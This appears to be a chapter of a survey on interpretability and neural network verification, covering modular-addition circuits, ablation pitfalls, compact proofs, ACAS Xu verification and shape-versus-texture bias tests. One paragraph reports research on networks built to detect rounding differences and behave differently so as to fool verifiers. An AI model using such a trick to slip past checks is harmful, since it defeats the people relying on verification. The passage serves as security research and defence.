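Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation procedure the Clock and described another that also gives perfect accuracy. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can only add the coordinates.

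The second network seemed to use the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 each add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the line through the centre that passes halfway between 12 and 1. Each sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices.

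The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause similar trouble. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8%. With three, it was 91.4%, while the ordinary network's was still 100%.

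Both complete networks gave the right answer every time, but their scores differed. For circle k, with w = 360°k/59, the two procedures score a candidate answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor lowers a Pizza network's confidence when a and b are far apart on the circle. For single circles in isolation, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who recorded only the top answer would have missed this difference.

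As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from constant to ordinary, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Many networks used neither algorithm, and by the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles.

The Clock and the Pizza both depend on cosines and sines at a few frequencies, so removing those frequencies would severely impair a network that used either. The earlier ablations are therefore strong evidence that Nanda and colleagues found the right frequencies, but much weaker evidence about how the network combines them.

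*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the Clock exists outside theory. The researchers downloaded one of Zhong's Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks, and looked at all the units with the same frequency together instead of one at a time. In both networks, over 99% of the variation in these units' inputs lay on a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, which is the Pizza's first step. Across 703 networks with a single hidden layer, ordinary and constant attention produced almost indistinguishable results. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible but does not arise naturally in training.

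A fourth type of network in their study received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, and represented them on a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of this surface, so the researchers regard all four types as variations of the same basic approach.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes that theme using the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when you divide it by 7 and 10 when you divide it by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only the number 10 fits both. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a handful of frequencies together pick out one. The theorem requires a modulus that splits into smaller factors, and 59 and 113 are prime, so the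 networks can only approximate it.

Whether two networks "use the same procedure" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza can likewise be different implementations of the same abstract algorithm, as long as both really occur in networks. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows why networks that learn their own representation of the numbers use far fewer frequencies than networks that don't.

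*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the units cooperate. The researchers trained a simpler two-layer network with 512 units on addition modulo 23. Each unit handled one frequency and gave a noisy signal, but the units for each frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancelled out, much as in a majority vote. The researchers proved that this arrangement approximately picks out the right answer in a version of the network whose units square their input.

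The explanation researchers find can also depend on their method of analysis. Networks that learned to multiply modulo p seemed to use a messy mixture of every frequency, but this was an artifact of the earlier analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used a method suited to multiplication and found a few clean frequencies. The networks turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

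### What an ablation can miss

Ablation has more general weaknesses that matter more in large language models than in a network trained only on modular addition. One is that other parts of the network may compensate for the ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Someone who saw only the small drop in performance would conclude that the first layer hardly mattered.

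Backup parts are hard to find because a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the main parts are working, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) explains. The paper's method removes the main parts first, then looks for components whose own removal has become more harmful. It recovered the backups that earlier researchers had documented in a well-studied circuit that a language model uses to work out who received something in a sentence.

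The effect of removing a component also depends on what replaces its output. Suppose a component outputs 5 whatever the input, and later layers have adjusted to that. Replacing the 5 with zero, the obvious choice, could wreck the network even though the component carries no information about the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason and lists alternatives, such as the component's average output or its output on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that does the least damage.

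Replacing activations with zero or with their average made little difference in the modular addition network. When Nanda and colleagues ablated a connection that bypasses the 512 units, the loss rose to 0.00000091 with zero and 0.00000073 with the average, and accuracy did not change. In larger models, the choice of replacement can affect the conclusion. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance if they set the others to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacements as different doses of one intervention, which would explain why they can give different estimates of how much a model compensates.

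A component can be necessary for an output without being sufficient to produce it. Cutting the power cable silences a radio, but the music doesn't come from the cable. If two components each carry the answer, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Whether copying a component's activity from another input can flip the output depends on one quantity, whether deleting the component would flip it depends on another, and the two are generally unrelated. The modular addition study is stronger than most on this point because the researchers tested both necessity and sufficiency, removing the key frequencies in one test and keeping only those frequencies in another.

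### Turning an explanation into a proof

A correct explanation of a network ought to make the network's accuracy easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers that had learned to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to check one by one, but with ten numbers there would be more than a billion billion.

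The networks gave more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and copied whatever they attended to. The order of the numbers had little effect.

This explanation lets a proof skip most of the inputs. In the list 17, 5, 60, 23, the largest number is 60, and the network gives its answer at the position of the last number, 23. Gross and colleagues proved that such a network is right on this list if it is right on every list made from 60, 23 and 17, and every list made from 60, 23 and 5, in which 60 is the largest number and 23 is last. So they had to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation, for instance by treating attention as depending on size alone and bounding the resulting error.

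| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |

These are averages over the 151 networks, whose true accuracy was 99.9%. The 70.2% is lower because the short proof can't rule out errors on the other 29.8% of inputs, even though the networks get nearly all of them right. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages, but a proof has to assume that those parts reduce accuracy as much as they could. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. It avoids having to choose a replacement value, but the resulting guarantee is well below the true accuracy.

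Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the simplified account of attention fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, with a tight guarantee showing that an explanation is accurate and a short proof showing that it is simple. The proofs cannot show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

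The main obstacle is that small errors build up if we assume the worst about how they combine. Gross and colleagues made this assumption after approximating several of a network's matrices separately, and the guarantee became worthless, although the real combined error was tiny. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

The latest extension, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), runs into the same difficulty. It aims to generate proofs automatically, because people have had to write one by hand for each network and task. It uses a *crosscoder*, a model trained to describe the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared set of features. The proof calculates a limit on the error in each layer by multiplying the previous layer's limit by the most that the layer could magnify an error, then adding the layer's own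 error. If each layer could double an error and added 0.1 of its own, the limit after ten layers would be about 102, which is too large to be useful. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee within single layers but none for the whole model.

For addition modulo 113, every input can be checked directly, so a shorter proof isn't needed to show that the answers are right. Compact proofs would become valuable for networks with too many inputs to check, but so far they have worked only for very small networks. Formal verification of larger networks usually proves narrower properties.

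### Addition without a last row

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a puzzle about finite evidence in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In it, a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. Every sum she had done before fits both rules.

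The sceptic can't make this objection to the modular addition network. A rival rule has to differ from addition modulo 113 on some pair of numbers, and a computer can check all 12,769 pairs. Any rule that matches the whole table is addition modulo 113, however it is worded. "Add modulo 113, but answer 5 if either number is above 200" is not a rival, because the concept is defined only for the pairs in the table and the network has no symbol for 201.

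Ordinary addition covers infinitely many sums, so a language model that reads numbers digit by digit could pass a billion tests and still follow a quus-like rule. For instance, it might add correctly up to the longest numbers in its training data but drop carried digits on longer ones. If we found a mechanism in the weights that carries digits properly, we would have good reason to expect correct answers on longer numbers, but the sceptic can ask whether that mechanism also has a limit.

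For a network, unlike a person, part of this question has a definite answer, because the trained weights fix its output for every input it can accept. If there is a maximum input length, the inputs are finite in number, though far too many to check. But the network then adds numbers only up to some length, and its weights can't determine whether it is adding with a limit or perfectly following a different rule. Kripke's answer for people was that we credit somebody with meaning "plus" when her answers agree with what other speakers expect. The standard for a network also comes from outside it, from the people who decided that it should add.

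## Aircraft collision avoidance: what formal proof establishes and what it leaves out

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so nobody can check every combination as researchers did with the 12,769 sums, but a proof can cover them all at once. The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises either "clear of conflict," meaning the aircraft can hold its course, or a left or right turn that is weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second).

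Developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they compressed the table into 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove that these prototype networks give sensible advice in particular situations.

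Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. There is a separate network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden units and produces a score for each of the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

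### A property in words and symbols

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, the formal version is:

For all ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int: if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

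All ten properties have the form "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P describes a set of inputs and Q describes acceptable outputs. The set contains infinitely many inputs, and a proof covers every one.

However, the formula covers a much narrower set of cases than the sentence does. It excludes an intruder directly ahead at 2,000 feet. It also excludes an intruder slightly to one side of a head-on course, because ψ runs from −π to π and the formula includes only values just below π, not those just above −π.

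### Searching for a counterexample

To prove such a property, a program searches for an input that satisfies P and produces an output that violates Q. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, includes a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and three hidden units, and seems to output the larger input. For example, it gives 3.049 for 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. Suppose we want its output to be within 0.1 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10.

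Each hidden unit is a *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into zero and passes on the rest. Once we know which units are passing their numbers on, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Only three combinations occur on this range. In two of them the error never exceeds 0.07. The third applies when the second input is less than about an eleventh of the first, and there the output is 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07. For inputs 10 and 0 the output is 10.85, so the property fails. The failures cover only about 4% of the square, so a handful of spot checks could easily miss them.

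With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It extends a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities. At first it allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. If it repairs the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of the unit. Within a case, the limits on some units often determine the states of others, and splitting on about 10% of the units was frequently enough. The property holds if every case ends in a contradiction.

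| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | held on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held on all |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held on all |
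| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A particular piece of advice in a particular region | 1 each | held on all |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the 35 failures of property 2, people blamed the property instead. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away, and people decided that this was acceptable. The search can find a mismatch between a network and a property, but it cannot determine which is wrong.

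### Ten properties and a collision

A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give terrible advice, because the properties leave out most situations. Six of them each apply to only one network. The properties also concern advice at a single moment, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of manoeuvres.

Property 3 illustrates the difference. At the lowest speeds it allows, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in 0.93 seconds. Even if the aircraft the network advises starts a strong turn instantly, it will move only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof establishes that the network won't output "clear of conflict" in this emergency, but its advice can hardly matter by then.

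Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice prevents collisions. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They combined the networks with a simple model of flight and generously assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. They still found starting positions from which the aircraft collide. The prototype's networks had therefore not learned to avoid collisions, although most of the proofs about them had succeeded.

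Comparing the networks with the lookup table at every entry would not show whether they have learned the intended concept either. The table has gaps between its entries, and Katz and colleagues report that the networks sometimes do better than the table because their outputs vary smoothly. The table is also only as good as the model of aircraft encounters its designers used to calculate it.

### What verifiers can handle now

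Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove property 6 for one network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The programs proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

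Not all of those 47 are faults. The competition tests the first four properties on all 45 networks, whereas Katz and colleagues excluded three networks when testing properties 3 and 4. Those three networks apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft won't lose vertical separation for at least a minute, so holding course may well be right.

Across the main part of the competition, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Size is a poor guide to what a proof says, though, because some problems about the largest network let only a single pixel of a photograph change. The difficulty also varies greatly:

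| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| Photograph classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. Eight of the thirteen entrants gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. Some benchmarks therefore contain hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. The organisers eventually want every verifier to output its proof so that others can check it.

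Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same prediction for the next token (a word or part of one) when its internal input numbers change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified about 40% of 50 samples. The certificates depend on a safety multiplier. Random tests and deliberate attacks found no false certificates at the value used, but this is experimental evidence rather than proof. Even a perfect certificate would show only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

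### The missing specification

The main problem is deciding what to prove, and faster verifiers would not help with that. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a short program computes factorials. Turing could prove this because the factorial has a mathematical definition to compare the program against. Albarghouthi calls such a match *functional correctness* and considers it an unrealistic goal for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly.

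For a cat classifier, P is easy to write because it only requires x to be an image of a certain size. Q has to require that the output is "cat" exactly when x shows a cat. Anyone who could write "x shows a cat" as a formula a computer can evaluate would already have a cat classifier. As Bollig puts it, if we could write down when a picture represents a dog or a cat, we probably wouldn't need a neural network.

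A neural network can be useful even when the correct answers are already available or are much easier to check than to find. The ACAS Xu developers already had a table of advice and trained networks to save memory. A network might also learn to guess the factors of large numbers, and anybody could check its guesses by multiplication. But checking an answer about "cat" or "pedestrian" requires recognising the animal or the person. Answers about "harm" are even harder to check, because people disagree about what counts.

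People can often write down part of a specification. One of Albarghouthi's examples is that a network describing a scene should be consistent. It should never report, for instance, that A is on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A. Proving this would exclude many wrong rules, but not those that misidentify the objects while keeping them in a possible order.

### Robust and wrong

The usual substitute for a full specification is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust within a distance δ of an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for local robustness at five inputs. For one of these inputs, they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05.

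This definition of robustness doesn't depend on which label is correct. Swapping the two labels of a perfectly robust classifier of cats and dogs would make its correct answers wrong, but every proof of its robustness would still hold.

A test on a few photographs would reveal the swap, so researchers usually count only images that the network also labels correctly. They call the share that passes both checks *certified accuracy*. One network in the 2026 competition correctly labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10. For 66.0% of the 10,000, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel and colour could alter the label. The specification combines people's labels for the photographs with the safe assumption that such a tiny change can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. It covers only a small region around each labelled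 photograph.

A proxy can pass this test too. Suppose the shading that revealed the direction in the striped images had been 0.05 per pixel instead of 0.01. The pixels would then sum to 147.2 for vertical stripes and 44.8 for horizontal ones. A change of up to 8/255 in each of the 1,024 pixels moves the sum by at most 32.1, which is too little to bring either sum across 96. The rule "vertical if the sum is above 96" would therefore have a certified accuracy of 100% on the training images. It would also misclassify every image with the shading reversed, and those wrong answers would be provably robust too.

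Researchers have tried to verify more meaningful changes. One set of problems in the competition concerns indoor photographs taken as a camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another concerns handwritten digits that lean to one side. Nobody has a formula for all the ways a digit can lean, so a second network generates the leaning digits. The proof covers whatever images that network can produce, which will be the wrong ones if the network has learned the wrong idea of leaning.

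The sentence classifiers come closest to a concept such as "harm". One classifies medical questions to help stop chatbots from giving dangerous advice. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The task is to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. Across the two classifiers, this succeeded for 418 boxes and failed for 662. However, a box may contain points that match no sentence, and another rewording of the same question may fall outside it, so experiments are still needed to test how well the box captures the question's meaning.

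### Three other obstacles

The first of these is computational. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which means that a method that was always fast could be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let A, B and C each be 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − C), which is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each condition in a puzzle, some choice of inputs makes the outputs add up to the number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

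Some questions are even *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. One example, which Bollig covers, is whether a recurrent network (one that processes sequences of any length) accepts any sequence at all. The result relies on exact numbers, which can store unlimited information, whereas real computers round. For ordinary ReLU networks of fixed size, properties made of linear inequalities are always decidable. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and at least two programs in the 2026 competition solved all 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks. Computational difficulty still limits which networks people can verify, but the limits have been easing since 2017.

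A second obstacle is drawing a conclusion about an unlimited range of situations from finitely many observations. The makers of an earlier collision avoidance system tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for networks with continuous inputs. A proof covers every input that P describes, but it can't show that P describes every input the sensors will deliver. People can learn that only from experience.

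The last of the three is the gap between the mathematical network and the program that runs. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used such arithmetic, so it was not guaranteed to be sound, meaning it might report a proof of something false. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers have since fixed the software on which they check counterexamples, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases still depend on how the computation is done.

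Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the gap can be exploited. Many verifiers compute bounds on the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. Those bounds may not hold for the deployed program, which may add the same numbers in a different order. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and these fooled every verifier they tested. This is a serious problem if the supplier of a network might be malicious. For an honestly trained network, a large enough safety margin in the property would usually cover the rounding errors. This problem concerns the finished network, unlike the 2019 argument from inexact computation, which was about training.

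All three obstacles also affect ordinary software. A sorting program can be too complicated to verify, receive unexpected inputs, or suffer from rounding errors. But people can specify exactly what it should do, which is to output the same items in order. They have no such specification for a cat classifier. Even if a computer with unlimited speed and exact arithmetic ran the classifier on every possible image, somebody would still have to decide which answers were right. This problem comes from the concept being classified, so a hand-written spam filter has it too.

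### Defining concepts in general

*On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) starts from a formal definition of an abstract concept. Under this definition, standard feedforward networks, in which signals pass one way, can capture only trivial concepts, regardless of their size and training data, though they can still be excellent classifiers. Networks with feedback can represent many more concepts but may be unable to learn them from a finite dataset.

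Physical objects are more tractable than abstract concepts in general. A finite network can encode a physical object, but to understand it, the learner needs some control over what it observes, such as being able to look at the object from another side. Achille and Soatto conclude that linking physical things to digital labels is possible in principle with finite time and resources.

They also argue that a network that has understood a concept can demonstrate this to others only through continued interaction and validation, so testing never ends. Their definition gives a formal reason why no fixed set of correct answers could settle whether a network has understood a concept. It does not supply the missing specification, because a general definition of concepts doesn't determine which images show a cat.

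### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to prove that a system is safe without establishing what its networks have learned. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *verifier* provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, is a co-author.

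The proposal is strongest for collision avoidance, because "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" is a precise statement about positions and the physics of flight is well understood. Bak and Tran's analysis had all three components, and it exposed a fatal flaw that checking the ten properties had not revealed. Engineers could also use a small, verified program to block any manoeuvre suggested by the network that would bring the aircraft too close, in which case they might not need to verify the network itself. Whatever proxy the network followed, the worst result would then be a needless detour.

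Critics reply that this shifts the empirical question to whether the world model is accurate. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model well. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight, so even if they had proved the networks safe, the proof would not have covered an intruder that turns.

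A safety proof can also depend on a concept that a network must recognise in sensor data. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. A verifier can prove that the car will stop in time for any stationary pedestrian detected at least 35 metres away. The proof doesn't cover whether the camera's network detects pedestrians, and no specification exists for that kind of claim.

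Advocates answer that every safety argument, including one based on testing, relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. The model can also be made conservative by allowing every turn an aircraft is physically capable of, instead of assuming that the intruder flies straight. If the system later observes something the model rules out, it can switch to a simple backup procedure.

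This is a good answer when people can replace a vague concept with a broader, measurable one. Aircraft, for example, have a maximum turn rate. A car can brake for any solid object in its path, whether or not it is a pedestrian, though it will sometimes stop unnecessarily. It is much less clear what could replace "harm" in the same way, since a chatbot that avoided every answer that might conceivably contribute to harm could answer almost nothing.

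## Shape or texture: altering images to find what a classifier relies on

Nobody can write a specification for "cat", so researchers usually test what a photograph classifier has learned by altering photographs and seeing how its output changes. The alterations are obvious to a person, unlike those in adversarial examples, and each targets a cue that the classifier might be using. The best-known finding is that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur, while people go by shape. Researchers have tested this in several ways since 2018, and the results have depended on how they altered the images.

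ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In ordinary photographs, cat fur nearly always comes with a cat's outline, so a network trained on ImageNet could use either to recognize a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a version of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, that could respond only to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Patches that small can't show a cat's outline, so even a fairly good score on ImageNet is poor evidence that a network uses shape.

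### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. Four networks trained on ImageNet did much worse on these than people did. But networks often fail on images that differ greatly from their training images, so the failures didn't show that the networks relied on texture. The researchers therefore made pictures that still looked somewhat like photographs but had the shape of one thing and the texture of another. They used *style transfer*, in which a program redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. For example, a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin produce a cat covered in elephant skin.

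This is a *cue-conflict* test. The researchers used 16 everyday categories and made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 in all. They left out of the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category. All four networks had correctly labelled every photograph and texture that went into the pictures. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers counted the answers that matched the shape or the texture:

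shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all four classified by texture more often than by shape. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The version limited to small patches reached only 10% accuracy on these pictures, even with five guesses. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the architecture can learn to use shape, but that training on ImageNet favors texture as a shortcut.

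Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that shape bias also depends on how people prepare the training photographs. Standard training uses a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which often cuts off the object's outline. Using the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random pieces, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing the convolutions with attention made little difference to shape bias.

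Hermann and colleagues also trained probes on a late layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 processing cue-conflict pictures. The probes identified the texture category 81% of the time and the shape category 66% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. A network that labels a picture of a cat with elephant-skin texture "elephant" may therefore still carry plenty of information about the cat's shape.

### Preference and reliance

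A cue-conflict picture has no right answer, and the human participants were told so in their instructions. Such a picture can show whether a network follows shape or texture when the two conflict, but not how much it needs either one to recognise a cat in an ordinary picture.

A classifier can have a shape bias of zero and still lose no accuracy when texture is removed. Suppose a classifier gives each category 3 points if the texture matches and 2 if the shape matches, then picks the category with the most points. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The classifier therefore follows texture whenever the two conflict, and its shape bias is zero. If the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other category gets none, so the classifier still answers correctly.

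Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this distinction and also find three faults in the original design:

- The texture images carried colour and shape as well as texture. The "texture" of a bottle, for instance, came from a photograph of many bottles side by side.
- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so evidence for the texture category filled more of the picture.
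- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Telling people to ignore the shapes doesn't settle the last point, because they answered with the same icons.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. The correct label doesn't change, because a cat without visible fur is still a cat.

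Burgert and colleagues disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3-by-3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide. Shuffling these destroys the overall outline but can leave a whole paw or wheel intact, which they call suppressing *global shape*. A 6-by-6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and breaks up the parts too, which they call suppressing *local shape*. Both grids preserve the texture inside each square, such as fur.

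To weaken texture, they used a *bilateral filter*, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those with similar colours. The filter blends strands of fur together but does little averaging across a sharp boundary, such as the edge of a dark cat against a pale wall. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

They then checked on 800 images that each alteration had affected the right cue. Their texture score combines local variation in brightness with the amount of fine detail. Their shape score compares edges and changes in brightness at each position before and after the alteration. A score of 1 means no loss:

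| Alteration | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary (Gaussian) blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |

This explains why they preferred the bilateral filter to ordinary blur, which damages shape more. The two main alterations also differ in strength, since the filter left half of the texture while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

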